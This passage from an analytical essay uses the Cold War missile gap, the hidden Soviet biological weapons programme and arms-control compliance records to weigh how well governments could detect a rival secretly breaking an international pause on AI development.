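Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. Western governments had few ways to check. U-2 spy planes photographed the main test sites but missed most of the areas where missiles might be, and the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. That August, American agencies still had not positively identified any operational launch site outside the test range. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* gives the agencies' competing forecasts for 1963, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives those for 1961.

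| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Most agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, consistently gave the highest estimates. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find missiles was important evidence, and that the other agencies overestimated the force because they dismissed that evidence.

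The first successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. A year later, US intelligence agencies had good coverage of just over half the areas most likely to hold ICBMs, and had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Most agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even that was probably too high, since the Soviet Union deployed only four of its first ICBMs, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

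Seeing half the country was enough to rule out a large secret force, as a rough calculation shows. To have 200 launchers, the Soviet Union would have needed 25 complexes of eight. If satellites had an even chance of seeing each complex, they would have found five or fewer only about once in 500 times. A single hidden complex would have gone unseen half the time, so ruling out a small secret force takes much more coverage than ruling out a large one.

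The same photographs supported earlier estimates that the Soviet Union had 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. But the ICBM gap favoured the United States by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. By then the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes in response to the Soviet launches of 1957.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

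President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders secretly decided to build a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

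Outsiders could see little of the Soviet biological weapons programme because much of the work took place in ostensibly civilian institutes. Vladimir Pasechnik directed one that officially worked on vaccines and crop protection, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). The clearest outward sign came in 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores over part of the city and six villages. By 1984 the United States was accusing Moscow of maintaining an offensive programme (U.S. State Department, 2020), but the Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors who could test the accusation.

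Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected in 1989 and revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation puts the workforce at more than 40,000, including 9,000 scientists. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992, and President Yeltsin publicly admitted the same year that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

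So thousands of people kept the secret for about 17 years after the convention. In the earlier example of an AI project with 300 staff, each person had a 0.5% chance of exposing it, which made exposure 78% likely. If only one of the 9,000 Soviet scientists exposed their programme in those 17 years, the same rate would give a group of 300 about a 3% chance of exposure. This comparison is crude because the workforce grew over time and Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad. But it suggests that a large staff offers much less protection in a closed society than the 0.5% figure implies.

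The Soviet programme also rested partly on a false suspicion about the United States. The United States had let journalists watch it destroy its biological weapons, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited the former American laboratories. The health minister who led the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists in the Soviet programme later recalled officials telling them in security briefings that the Americans were still developing biological weapons.

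Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known better. There were also other motives for the program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, promoted the weapons partly because military money would help Soviet biology catch up with the West. Nixon's decision was real and visible restraint, but the Soviet Union did not return it, and might have gone ahead whatever it believed about the Americans.

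### How often states break arms agreements

Three cases cannot show how often states cheat. To measure that, researchers would need a list of agreements and a reliable count of breaches, including undiscovered ones. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) provides such a list, covering 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% of them have no oversight, so a clean record under one of those may mean only that nobody checked. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, so the best evidence about compliance comes mostly from one unusual period.

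Official accusations are another possible source of evidence. By 1985 the United States had listed nine Soviet violations, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. But an accuser's list can include false charges and can miss a great deal, as American estimates of the Soviet biological programme did.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, says that hostile authoritarian states "typically violate arms control restrictions that become inconvenient". This is hard to test, because if such a state keeps to a limit for thirty years, one can always say that the limit was never inconvenient. The institute's fullest comparison, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), covers Germany after the First World War, a Soviet radar, Iraq and North Korea. Because it selects its cases for their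 violations, it can show how governments respond to cheating but not how common cheating is. Its Iraqi case also runs to 2003, by which time the suspected weapons programmes had been dormant for years.

There is more evidence on the effects of violations. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that cheating need not destroy an agreement or prevent the next one. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and it also violated the SALT II limits on nuclear forces. Neither agreement collapsed, and the two governments negotiated the 1987 INF Treaty before Moscow dealt with the violations in 1989. A flawed agreement can also remain useful. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory, gave Washington information about Russian activity in Ukraine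 in 2014, even though Washington already doubted Russian compliance.

The Hudson Institute's *Arms Control* describes the same history more critically, as a series of large violations that Washington was too slow to confront. Both accounts may be right about the facts, but they differ on whether keeping the agreement was worth tolerating the breach. That depends on what the breach made possible. One radar could not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, so the United States could safely spend years arguing about it.

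Tolerating violations may still be risky when they accumulate. Using data on nuclear weapons programmes, Kaplow (2022) argues in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* that states are more likely to comply as time passes with few violations, and more likely to cheat as violations increase. Egel and Vaynman note that North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not lead other states to rush to build nuclear weapons. Both findings can hold if members can tolerate one isolated breach but not a growing number. An AI pause between two states would lack that margin, since a single violator would be half the membership.

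### What carries over to AI

Governments can make both errors, but their famous mistakes are a poor guide to how often they make each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 governments suspect a rival of secret arming and 20 are right. If historians write about half of the correct suspicions but only one in eight of the false ones, they will cover ten of each, and a reader will think that suspicions are right half the time. Programmes that are never discovered distort the record further, because they make correct suspicions look false. Even if the three cases here were a random sample, one correct suspicion out of three would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%.

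The physical traces each technology leaves are more instructive. The table compares the technologies on the features that determine how easily a state could hide a programme and how soon its rival would need to know about it.

| | Size of site | People who must know | Civilian cover | Speed of breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1940s | Huge factories | Thousands | Good for reactor research, poor for the factories | About three years from the American decision to build |
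| ICBMs, around 1960 | Large, fixed launch complexes | Factory workers, builders and launch crews | Partial, since the same rockets launched satellites | About 18 months or more per launch site |
| Soviet biological weapons | Ordinary-looking laboratories and plants | Thousands, though a small programme needs far fewer | Very good, through vaccines and farming | Perhaps weeks once plants were ready |
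| AI | A large data centre for a big training run, an office for research | Hundreds, and fewer as AI automates the work | Very good, since the same chips run commercial models | Disputed, from days to years |

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places the computing behind frontier AI between missiles and biology in how easily it can be verified. Satellites can find a large data centre much as Corona found launch complexes, but they can't show whether the work inside is permitted. For hidden research on better algorithms, the Soviet institutes are the closer precedent. The missile gap is therefore a reason for optimism only about finding large secret data centres.

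In all three cases the truth emerged slowly. The Allies needed more than two years after Compton's warning to establish that Germany had no bomb, and American agencies took nearly four years to correct their first big missile forecast. In Gan's main example, a government has at most 12 months to discover and respond to an AI breakout. Daley warns that if monitors detect a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, they provide "information, not a warning". The comparison is somewhat unfair to an AI agreement, because none of the three cases involved inspectors with a right to look. But it shows how slowly national intelligence can work alone, and a government would have to rely on it if a rival agreed to a pause but refused inspections.

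More evidence might not settle the argument inside a government either. Groves and the Air Force held out after other officials had changed their minds. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Daley observes that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a technical calculation. People with a stake in the answer also influence that judgement. Compton, the Air Force and Ovchinnikov all had projects that gained from alarm about a rival, and an AI company that wants public money or lighter regulation would gain from it too.

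Missing a secret programme and suspecting one that doesn't exist do different amounts of harm, and AI could change how the two errors compare. The United States suffered surprisingly little from underestimating the Soviet biological programme. No evidence has emerged that Moscow used the new weapons in war, and American nuclear forces gave it a strong reason not to. A missed AI breakout could be far worse if it left the other side with no way to retaliate, which is an argument for acting on weak evidence. But a false alarm would also do serious harm, because a government that resumed development would restart a race that might end in catastrophe for both sides.

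Much therefore depends on what a government does when it first becomes suspicious. In the 1950s the United States responded to a supposed Soviet lead in missiles by building more of its own and by funding spy planes and satellites. The planes and satellites eventually showed that the lead did not exist, but the United States kept the missiles it had built. Under an AI pause, a suspicious government could demand an inspection or prepare to restart its own training without yet doing so. It could easily drop either measure if the suspicion turned out to be false, but if it resumed the race, it could not unlearn what it had discovered.
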